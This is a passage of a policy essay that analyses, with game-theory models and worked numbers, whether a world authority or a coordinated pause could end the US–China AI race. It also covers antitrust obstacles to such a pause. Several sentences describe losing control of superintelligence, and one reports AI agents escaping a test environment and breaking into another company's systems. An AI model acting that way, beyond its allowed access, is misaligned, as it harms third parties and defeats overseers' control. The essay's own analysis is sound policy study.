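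Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose the AI race carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and a world authority would remove two thirds of it. The risk would fall to 5 per cent, a gain of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the authority would increase the chance of a lasting global tyranny. The gain disappears when

extra chance of tyranny × badness of tyranny = 10 percentage points,

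where a badness of 1 means that tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophe.

| How bad lasting tyranny is, compared with the catastrophe | Extra chance of tyranny that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 100% |
| Half as bad | 20% |
| Equally bad | 10% |
| Twice as bad | 5% |
| Ten times as bad | 1% |

People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the authority. If the catastrophe is human extinction, someone might consider tyranny much less bad, because people would survive and might one day be free. Caplan notes that about three quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate. But he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The more permanent a tyranny would be, the harder it would be to escape, and the less risk of it a reasonable person would accept.

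The table includes only the extra chance of tyranny, because the race could also lead to tyranny. Caplan puts the chance of tyranny in a world with one country at 25 per cent, although his figure covers a much longer period than the race. On that figure, if the race carried no risk of tyranny, the authority would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. If the race carried a 15 per cent risk of tyranny, the authority would add only 10 percentage points, and it would be worthwhile as long as tyranny was less bad than the catastrophe.

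An attempt to create the authority might also fail or start a war. Suppose the attempt has a one in five chance of success and adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe whether or not it succeeds. The expected gain is a fifth of 10 points, or 2 points, which the added risk cancels. On these numbers, the attempt would not be worth making even if the authority could never become a tyranny. With an even chance of success, the expected gain would be 5 points, or 3 after subtracting the added risk.

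A weaker arrangement could do better than a world government even if it removed less of the danger. Suppose a treaty cut the risk of catastrophe by a third, or 5 percentage points, and added 1 point to the risk of tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the treaty would have a net benefit of 4 points, while a world government that cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 points and added 10 to the risk of tyranny would have no net benefit.

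## Whether competition makes AI more dangerous and forces both sides to race

A global authority that ended the AI race between the United States and China would make AI safer only to the extent that the race makes it more dangerous. The case for such an authority also assumes that each country must race even if it would rather not. Researchers have examined both assumptions with mathematical models, and the results depend heavily on what a country fears most.

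### Three ways a race could end badly

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. It could lose the race, since at most one country can win. It could provoke a war. Either country could also reach superintelligence and then lose control of it.

Competition over AI could lead to war in several ways. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A state might also attack first to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues are unsure about this last possibility, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a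 nuclear power over a data centre. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

An AI race carries a danger that past arms races did not have, which is losing control of the technology itself. Unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, so a country in a hurry has less time for alignment and more reason to move researchers and money away from it. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Racing also makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety, and secrecy makes public debate harder.

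Even while competing, each country has a reason to share safety methods, because neither gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did this during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Fear of losing pushes a state to race harder, but it may also hold back for fear of war or of losing control of AI. Most models of the race are attempts to work out which of these fears has more effect on what states do.

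### A model of skimping on safety

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works without causing a disaster.

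A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning. But the others reason in the same way, so they all become less safe and none gains an advantage. If there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each settles on a safety level of

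μ / (e × n),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2, which means the luckiest team can lead the unluckiest by up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

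| Risk of disaster when μ = 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how rivals are doing raises the risk because a team that finds one close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. When every team knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one ahead by 1 or more takes no risk.

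Risk in this model is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, but if they know their own, it can be safer for them to know each other's too. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 72 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 35 per cent when each knows both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) likewise find in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that information about rivals has two opposing effects on risk. They add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide them.

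This suggests that inspections could add to the danger by revealing that the race is close. That risk comes from reporting how strong a rival is. Inspectors can also report whether a rival is keeping a promise, which the 2013 model does not cover because its teams choose once and cannot respond to what the others do. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would report only whether a project was within agreed limits, which would avoid most of the problem.

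### Paying a rival to stay out

A leader might also keep a rival out of the race by sharing some of its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power.

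When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is small, the follower would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is very large, the leader has little to fear and no reason to share.

Sharing knowledge can also keep a rival out of the race when payments would not. A country that took money to stay out would fall further behind each year until it could no longer threaten to return, and the leader would then stop paying. Expecting this, the country would refuse the money. Shared knowledge keeps the country close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager find that a knowledge-sharing deal can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

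On this reasoning, American chip controls hold China back, which may make Beijing more willing to accept a bargain but also gives Washington less reason to offer one. The bigger difficulty is that Beijing would have to let the United States reach the most powerful AI first in exchange for useful technology. If that AI brought a decisive advantage, Washington would no longer need to honour the deal.

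### Are the two states trapped?

Katzke and Futerman, who regard the race as an assurance game, show how a country that does not want to win can still race purely out of fear that its rival will. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer.

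They also argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control both worse and more likely. An AI able to defeat every army would be a deadly threat if it escaped, and an AI that improved fast enough to surpass all rivals might also improve too fast for the methods of controlling it to keep up. People who race because they expect a decisive advantage should therefore be especially afraid of losing control of their AI if they win.

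*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by giving states a different aim. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If a state slows down for safety while its rival continues, its security falls, so both states cut their work on alignment to the minimum. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, but only because the measure of security leaves out catastrophe. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a future one. Many governments may think this way, but that does not show they would still do so as the danger of misalignment came closer. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also finds a prisoner's dilemma in AI development, with the explicit condition that racing must be the better choice whatever others do.

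Roussel and colleagues put both fears into one model. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on five things:

- how far one state is ahead
- how much better it is to win than to let the other side win safely
- how bad it would be to lose control, compared with the benefit of winning
- how uncertain the outcome is for a given lead
- how much risk a racing state takes.

They find four possible situations, which they call worlds.

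| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Each thinks losing control would be so bad that racing is not worth it. |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure of the other. |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a loss of control. |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader will probably win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake. |

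Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. Helping China catch up to calm the race could therefore make preemption more likely, unless the help comes with an agreement.

Roussel and colleagues assume that the winner of an AI race has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They base the figure on surveys in which the typical researcher put the chance of human extinction at about 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, however, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. These surveys covered AI in general and did not measure how much racing adds to the risk. Yet the model assigns no risk to a pause, so it attributes the whole 15 per cent to racing.

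### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and has the same structure as that model. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90 per cent of the time.

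A lone racer therefore wins safely 76.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.85) and causes a catastrophe 13.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.15). The same method gives the other payoffs.

| What a state can expect | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **It races** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by racing as long as C is below about 2, and if its rival races, that threshold rises to about 21.7. The two thresholds divide the possible values of C into three ranges.

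| Cost of catastrophe (C) | The game | What mutual restraint needs |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | A penalty for racing or a reward for pausing |
| About 2 to 21.7 | Assurance game | Enough confidence that the other side will pause |
| Above about 21.7 | Pausing is always best | Only that each state sees the danger |

Within the middle range, the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause falls quickly as C rises. At a C of 3, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 67 per cent likely to pause too. At 5 the figure is 38 per cent, and at 10 it is 14 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks could be far from perfect is therefore right for a state that greatly fears catastrophe, but not for one that fears it only moderately.

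#### What C measures

C compares how much worse ruin is than losing with how much worse losing is than winning. If a government thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction, C is close to zero and the government is in a prisoner's dilemma, however much it fears extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" and accept a high risk of losing control.

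Making a loss less frightening is therefore one way to change the game. If the winner shared enough to make a safe loss worth 0.5 instead of 0, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a C of about 0.5. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could do as much to end the dilemma as a large increase in fear of catastrophe, but the loser would have to trust a winner that no longer needed its help.

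The example also assumes that a pause only delays the contest and that one of the two states eventually wins, so mutual restraint is worth just 0.5 to each, an even chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. If both states valued that lasting stand-off at 0.8, mutual restraint would be worth more to each than racing alone, even at a C of 0. Much of the dispute over which game the states are playing is about what happens after the pause. This also affects the design of an agreement, because two states may accept a lasting halt more readily than a short pause followed by a resumed race.

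#### How far the numbers can move

The boundaries depend on figures that nobody knows. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and everything else stayed the same, the prisoner's dilemma would last until C reached about 7.9. If racing carried a 30 per cent risk, the dilemma would end when C reached about 0.5. If a pause still left a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the dilemma would end when C reached about 3.2.

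In the basic case of Roussel and colleagues' formulas, where the rivals are equal and the winner takes everything, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when C reaches about 1.6, and pausing is always best when C is above about 8.9. Those figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 when the outcome is harder to predict, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. The models therefore show that moderate changes in belief could move the United States and China from one game to another, but they cannot establish which game the two states are playing.

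### How large a penalty has to be

When C is 1, the example is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing too and 0.63 by racing, so once both have paused, an expected penalty of 0.13 for racing is enough to keep them paused. If its rival races, the state gets 0.275 by racing too and −0.035 by pausing, so an expected penalty of 0.31 would make pausing the best choice whatever the rival did.

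The expected penalty is the chance of incurring it multiplied by its size.

| Chance that a racing state incurs the penalty | Size of penalty needed to sustain mutual restraint |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 1.30 |

Better detection can greatly reduce the penalty needed. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, the penalty need only be about a seventh of the value of winning, but at 10 per cent it must exceed the value of winning.

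The penalty in this calculation could be lost trade, an end to chip supplies or a rival's return to racing, so it would not have to come from a world state. Sabotage would instead work by lowering the chance of winning. At a C of 1, a state would gain nothing by racing alone if sabotage cut its chance of victory from 90 per cent to about 71 per cent.

A penalty is useless if it comes after a breakout has given one side a decisive advantage, but a world authority would also have to act before that point. It would do better than two rivals watching each other only if it noticed a breach sooner, acted faster or had more force to use.

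### Races that last for years

In the example, each state chooses once, but a real race goes on for years, and each side can watch what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study such a race between two companies, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company can change its development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily. When the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing AI remains ahead until safety research catches up.

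Much like the worked example, the model has three ranges of risk. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing, or slowing down to let safety research catch up, is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, so one pair of companies could race while an identical pair paced, because of what each company expected its rival to do. The companies in the model care only about profit. Restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

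Faster progress in safety also makes restraint easier, because companies that can safely advance at nearly full speed give up little by keeping to the safe pace. But even with very fast safety research, each company may still race if it expects the other to. Patience also makes restraint easier, because a patient company cares more about the future profits that a disaster would destroy.

Unlike the 2013 model, Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that information about rivals can help companies show restraint. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new systems before releasing them, because a longer delay lets a company build a bigger secret lead before its rival reacts. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a company to cut corners in a race with only one move, but when there are many moves, knowing what a rival is doing lets a company respond to a breach.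 The real race is closer to the many-move case, since developers make new choices every few months. This supports openness about AI that companies have built but not released.

### How people and companies behave

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people, rather than the rational players in models, behave in a simplified race. More than 300 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

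The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. However, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

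Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, which makes the patterns weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might behave differently if one player's carelessness could ruin both, or if they were running a government.

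Changes to developers' published safety promises offer some evidence from the real race. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

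Both changes fit the pattern in the experiment, since each company made its caution depend on how cautious others were. But a changed promise does not prove that a company took less care in practice, and a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could still blame its rivals. Neither company was talking only about China, so a deal between the two governments would not by itself remove this pressure.

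But after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Their support, like Amodei's conditional support for a pause, is only weak evidence of an assurance game.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be involved. Adding players usually worsens the outcome in the 2013 model, and Roussel and colleagues expect the same in theirs. *Strategic Preemption* also assumes that safety research progresses at the same fixed rate for everyone, although governments and companies choose how much to spend on it.

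The models also represent each country as a single decision-maker. An American president faces elections and may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term survival. An AI company may gain from a race that harms its own country. Roussel and colleagues mention such conflicts of interest within countries but do not model them.

War is also missing, although it is one of the three dangers Rendall and colleagues describe. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing for superintelligence would face a dilemma over secrecy, because rivals who can steal its work will keep up, leaving it little gain from racing, while rivals who can't may attack. Including the risk of war would make racing less attractive. If racing alone also brought a 5 per cent chance of a war as bad as losing control, the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example would end at a C of about 1.4 instead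 of 2.

Finally, the worked example gives both states the same fears. Suppose instead one puts C at 1 and the other at 5. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer to pause if the first did, but it will race rather than be left behind. One state that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore enough to start a race the other does not want. An expected penalty of 0.13 on the first state alone would be enough to make mutual restraint stable, so it matters which country, if either, would race regardless.

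## Who is racing, and whether one government would stop them

A state that fears catastrophe may still race if it expects its rival to, so the actual aims of the United States and China matter a great deal. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak. There is much stronger evidence that American AI companies are racing each other, even though they are already subject to the same government.

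### What the two countries are aiming for

American leaders often describe AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The US government has acted less consistently, repeatedly loosening its controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to build one. The sales make more sense if officials are competing for customers.

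China has large ambitions too. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese investment in AI would reach up to 700 billion yuan (about $98 billion) that year, more than half of it from the government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI would learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already promised 380 billion yuan for computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

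At least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, says it is aiming for superintelligence. But Alibaba rents out computing power, so it gains when customers expect AI to need a lot of it. Its roadmap also reveals little about the government's intentions. Mateusz found that the Communist Party had stated no clear view on seeking a decisive advantage through AI, and that it treated AI as one priority among many and was mostly interested in particular uses. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that when a commission advising Congress called for a new Manhattan Project, its report cited no evidence for its claims about Beijing's intentions.

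Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues cited this conclusion in October 2026 to support their view that China does not yet appear intent on such a race. They added that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

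Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence, because the leading American developers are civilian companies too, and a secret state project would leave few public traces. Much of the evidence about China's aims also dates from 2025 or earlier, and a government can change its mind quickly. It seems nobody has shown that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, but it could still start.

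### How close China is

The models Chinese companies release are close behind American ones. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months, and 1a3orn put it at about eight. Companies may have stronger systems they haven't released, so the gap between the most advanced projects could be larger.

The difference in computing power is much greater, about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. In 2025, Triolo expected American controls to make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips in large numbers, but he expected the pressure to ease as China made more of its own.

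Neither gap shows whether China is trying to win. Its government might be building less computing capacity because it isn't trying to win, or because it can't get enough chips. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. China has plenty of energy, so electricity is probably not the main limit.

The decision to release models is a little more informative, because a state that planned to dominate the world through AI would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their best work to its rival. But releasing free models also helps a company that is behind win users, and it could stop once it took the lead.

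The small gap between the United States and China could be dangerous even if China is not trying to win. Roussel and colleagues found that two states are most likely to race out of fear when they are nearly level. An American official who sees a gap of only a few months has little time to find out what China intends.

### How talk of a race can start one

Triolo describes the arms race as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2021 and 2022, researchers who wanted to prevent the misuse of AI proposed controlling it through chips. American policymakers then used the idea against China, and in October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and the tools for making them. In April 2025 it also banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. Meanwhile, Huawei worked to rebuild the whole Chinese chip industry. Americans can take that effort as proof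 that China was racing all along.

The worked example in the previous section shows how beliefs alone could produce this result. If the loss from a catastrophe is five times the difference between winning and losing, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 38 per cent likely to pause. Suppose Beijing puts the chance at 50 per cent, then hears American leaders promise to win and lowers it to 30. It should then race, even if American plans have not changed.

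A crash programme would send a stronger signal than a speech. Mateusz points out that the Manhattan Project and the bombs dropped on Japan led the Soviet Union to develop its own nuclear arsenal. If Congress funded a similar project for AI because it believed China already had one, China might start one in response. The race could begin even if AI could never give either country a decisive advantage, as long as both governments believed it might. They would then take all the risks of a race and end in a stand-off.

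People with something to gain can encourage such beliefs. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign dangers. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is one example. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers. By then the United States was building missiles much faster, which gave Moscow a reason to catch up.

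Triolo fears that talk of a race could also change how companies compete. He counted about a dozen major developers in each country. If the governments decided that only one or two companies could win, they might direct chips to those companies and work closely with them. Competition among many businesses would then become a contest between national champions, each a target for the other government.

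The debate has changed a lot since 2017, when Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He now wants the United States to keep as large a lead as possible.

Avoiding talk of a race would probably not be enough to prevent one. If AI research became largely automated and progress sped up sharply, Beijing would notice even if American officials never mentioned a race. But the two governments would have more time to reach an agreement if neither had already decided that the other was trying to defeat it.

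### A race under one government

American AI companies share the same courts, taxes and police, so they offer a test of whether a common government ends a race, and so far it has not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among the companies' leaders that progress may have to slow but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios.

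Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). This is one former employee's judgement, but Amodei himself has warned that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom.

The companies want customers and investment, and would want them even if China were not in the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies in an open race for market share and investors' cash. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

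Companies sometimes pause on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its development in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a pause after an accident is easier to justify than a general slowdown. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

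#### When the law stands in the way of restraint

A common government can make a slowdown harder. American antitrust law forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but ordinarily rule an agreement to limit output illegal without hearing a justification. A joint pause in developing and selling AI models could look like such an agreement.

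Felstead discusses a scheme in which evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other companies stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the scheme.

| Form of pause | Legal risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have not agreed anything | Small, because rivals can carry on |
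| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still holds back the others | Larger, if the companies obey the auditor |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court might treat this as a limit on output | Largest, if they can check on each other |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. An appeal to safety might not help. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The court saw this as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic about AI, since the danger is catastrophic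 and falls mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. Six days after Amodei's call, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The four allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer also argues that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control the safeguards through private deals.

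A complaint is only an allegation, and a public agreement among four men is much looser than a formal pause. But the suit shows that friendly officials could not protect the companies just by declining to prosecute, because customers and state attorneys general can also sue.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked Washington for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history cooperate in this way. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

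Critics are right that leading companies could use a safety agreement to preserve their lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning when it asked everyone to slow down. Felstead shares some of this suspicion and would allow only narrow cooperation, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring with their competitors.

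Under that solution, the government would decide when everyone slows down, which OpenAI has also said it wants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's position was that no single company should decide the pace and democratic governments must set the rules. But Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, so the companies had neither clear permission to slow down together nor an order to do so.

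#### The Army, the Air Force and their missiles

Parts of a government can race each other too. In November 1955 the American defence secretary, Charles Wilson, approved two missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles. The Air Force built Thor, and the Army built Jupiter, at first with the Navy's help. The missiles did nearly the same job, and each service wanted to prove that its own was better.

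A year later Wilson gave the Air Force sole control over the use of such missiles and limited the Army to missiles with a range of up to about 200 miles, but he let it keep developing Jupiter. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the US government ordered both missiles into production.

Wilson had authority over both services, but he used it late and only in part. The rivalry was still much less dangerous than the one with the Soviet Union, because the Army and the Air Force were competing for money and missions, and neither expected the other to attack it. Fear of a foreign power also helped save the second missile. Agencies of a world government would lack that excuse for duplicating each other's work, though they could find other excuses.

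### What a sovereign can do, and whether it does

Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but Rendall and colleagues note that this is difficult beyond a sovereign state's borders. A world government would have no such borders, so it could regulate American and Chinese companies and anyone who tried to replace them. This matters because a 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

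It would have four main powers over a race:

- It could license development, so that a company gained nothing by skipping a required test.
- It could tax the winner and share the proceeds, which would make losing less costly.
- It could merge projects, leaving fewer competitors.
- It could order a project to stop.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of what taxes and mergers might achieve. The table uses their formula for teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, with the range of capability, μ, set at 1.

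| Risk of disaster when μ = 1 | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |

With two teams, a tax that gave the loser a third of the winner's gain would halve enmity from 1 to 0.5, because the loser would receive half as much as the winner kept. The model counts only the danger from racing, so zero danger in the model does not mean the AI would be safe. Still, it suggests that a sovereign could remove much of the pressure to race without banning AI.

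Licensing could take several forms. Parekh (2026) explains in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Amodei prefers "checkpoints". For instance, a model that could break out of common test environments would need certified safety properties before release. Amodei thinks companies could get round limits on compute more easily than checkpoints.

The United States has already shown that it can stop a model within hours. On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's proposal that the government block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Two days later the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline that day. In Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company complained that the order neither specified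 the national security concerns nor followed a clear legal process. Parekh writes that the models were offline for twenty days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too.

The order dealt with who could use the models and did nothing to slow the training of new ones. Earlier that month, Trump had signed a separate order letting the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if their developers agreed. The US government therefore has great power over AI companies but has chosen not to use it to slow them down.

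A world government would lack one of Washington's reasons for regulating AI lightly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the United States cannot pause because China will not, but that argument would make no sense if the same law bound both countries. This is the best argument that a world government would regulate AI more firmly than Washington does. But Trump has also said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and that objection does not depend on China. A world government would want growth and tax revenue, and rich companies would lobby it. It might also let AI advance quickly because its citizens wanted the medicines and wealth that AI could bring.

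### The contest to control the authority

The United States and China would keep competing inside a world government, over votes, senior posts and the choice of inspectors. If that government built the most powerful AI itself, whoever controlled its governing board would gain much of what each country hopes to win in the current race.

In a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, rivals spend resources to win a prize, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half of it between them. With ten equal rivals, the total rises to 90 per cent. If the prize doubles in value, so does the spending. A post that controlled the world's only superintelligence would be worth more than any office in history, and some factions might use force or fraud as well as persuasion to win it.

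The contest could also make the authority less careful. A group that expected to lose control of the board in two years would have a reason to finish a superintelligence before then and give it goals that suited the group. Merging every laboratory would not prevent this rush, because it would happen inside the merged project. If one side concluded that it had lost control for good, it might leave the union and start a secret project, which would restart the original race with even less trust.

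Controlling the authority would be less valuable if it could only license and inspect other people's work, because building advanced AI would be its most valuable power. Short terms would also reduce what each winner gained. Both measures would make seizing the authority less tempting, but short terms could encourage its leaders to rush if it kept an AI project of its own.

### Which parts of the race would end

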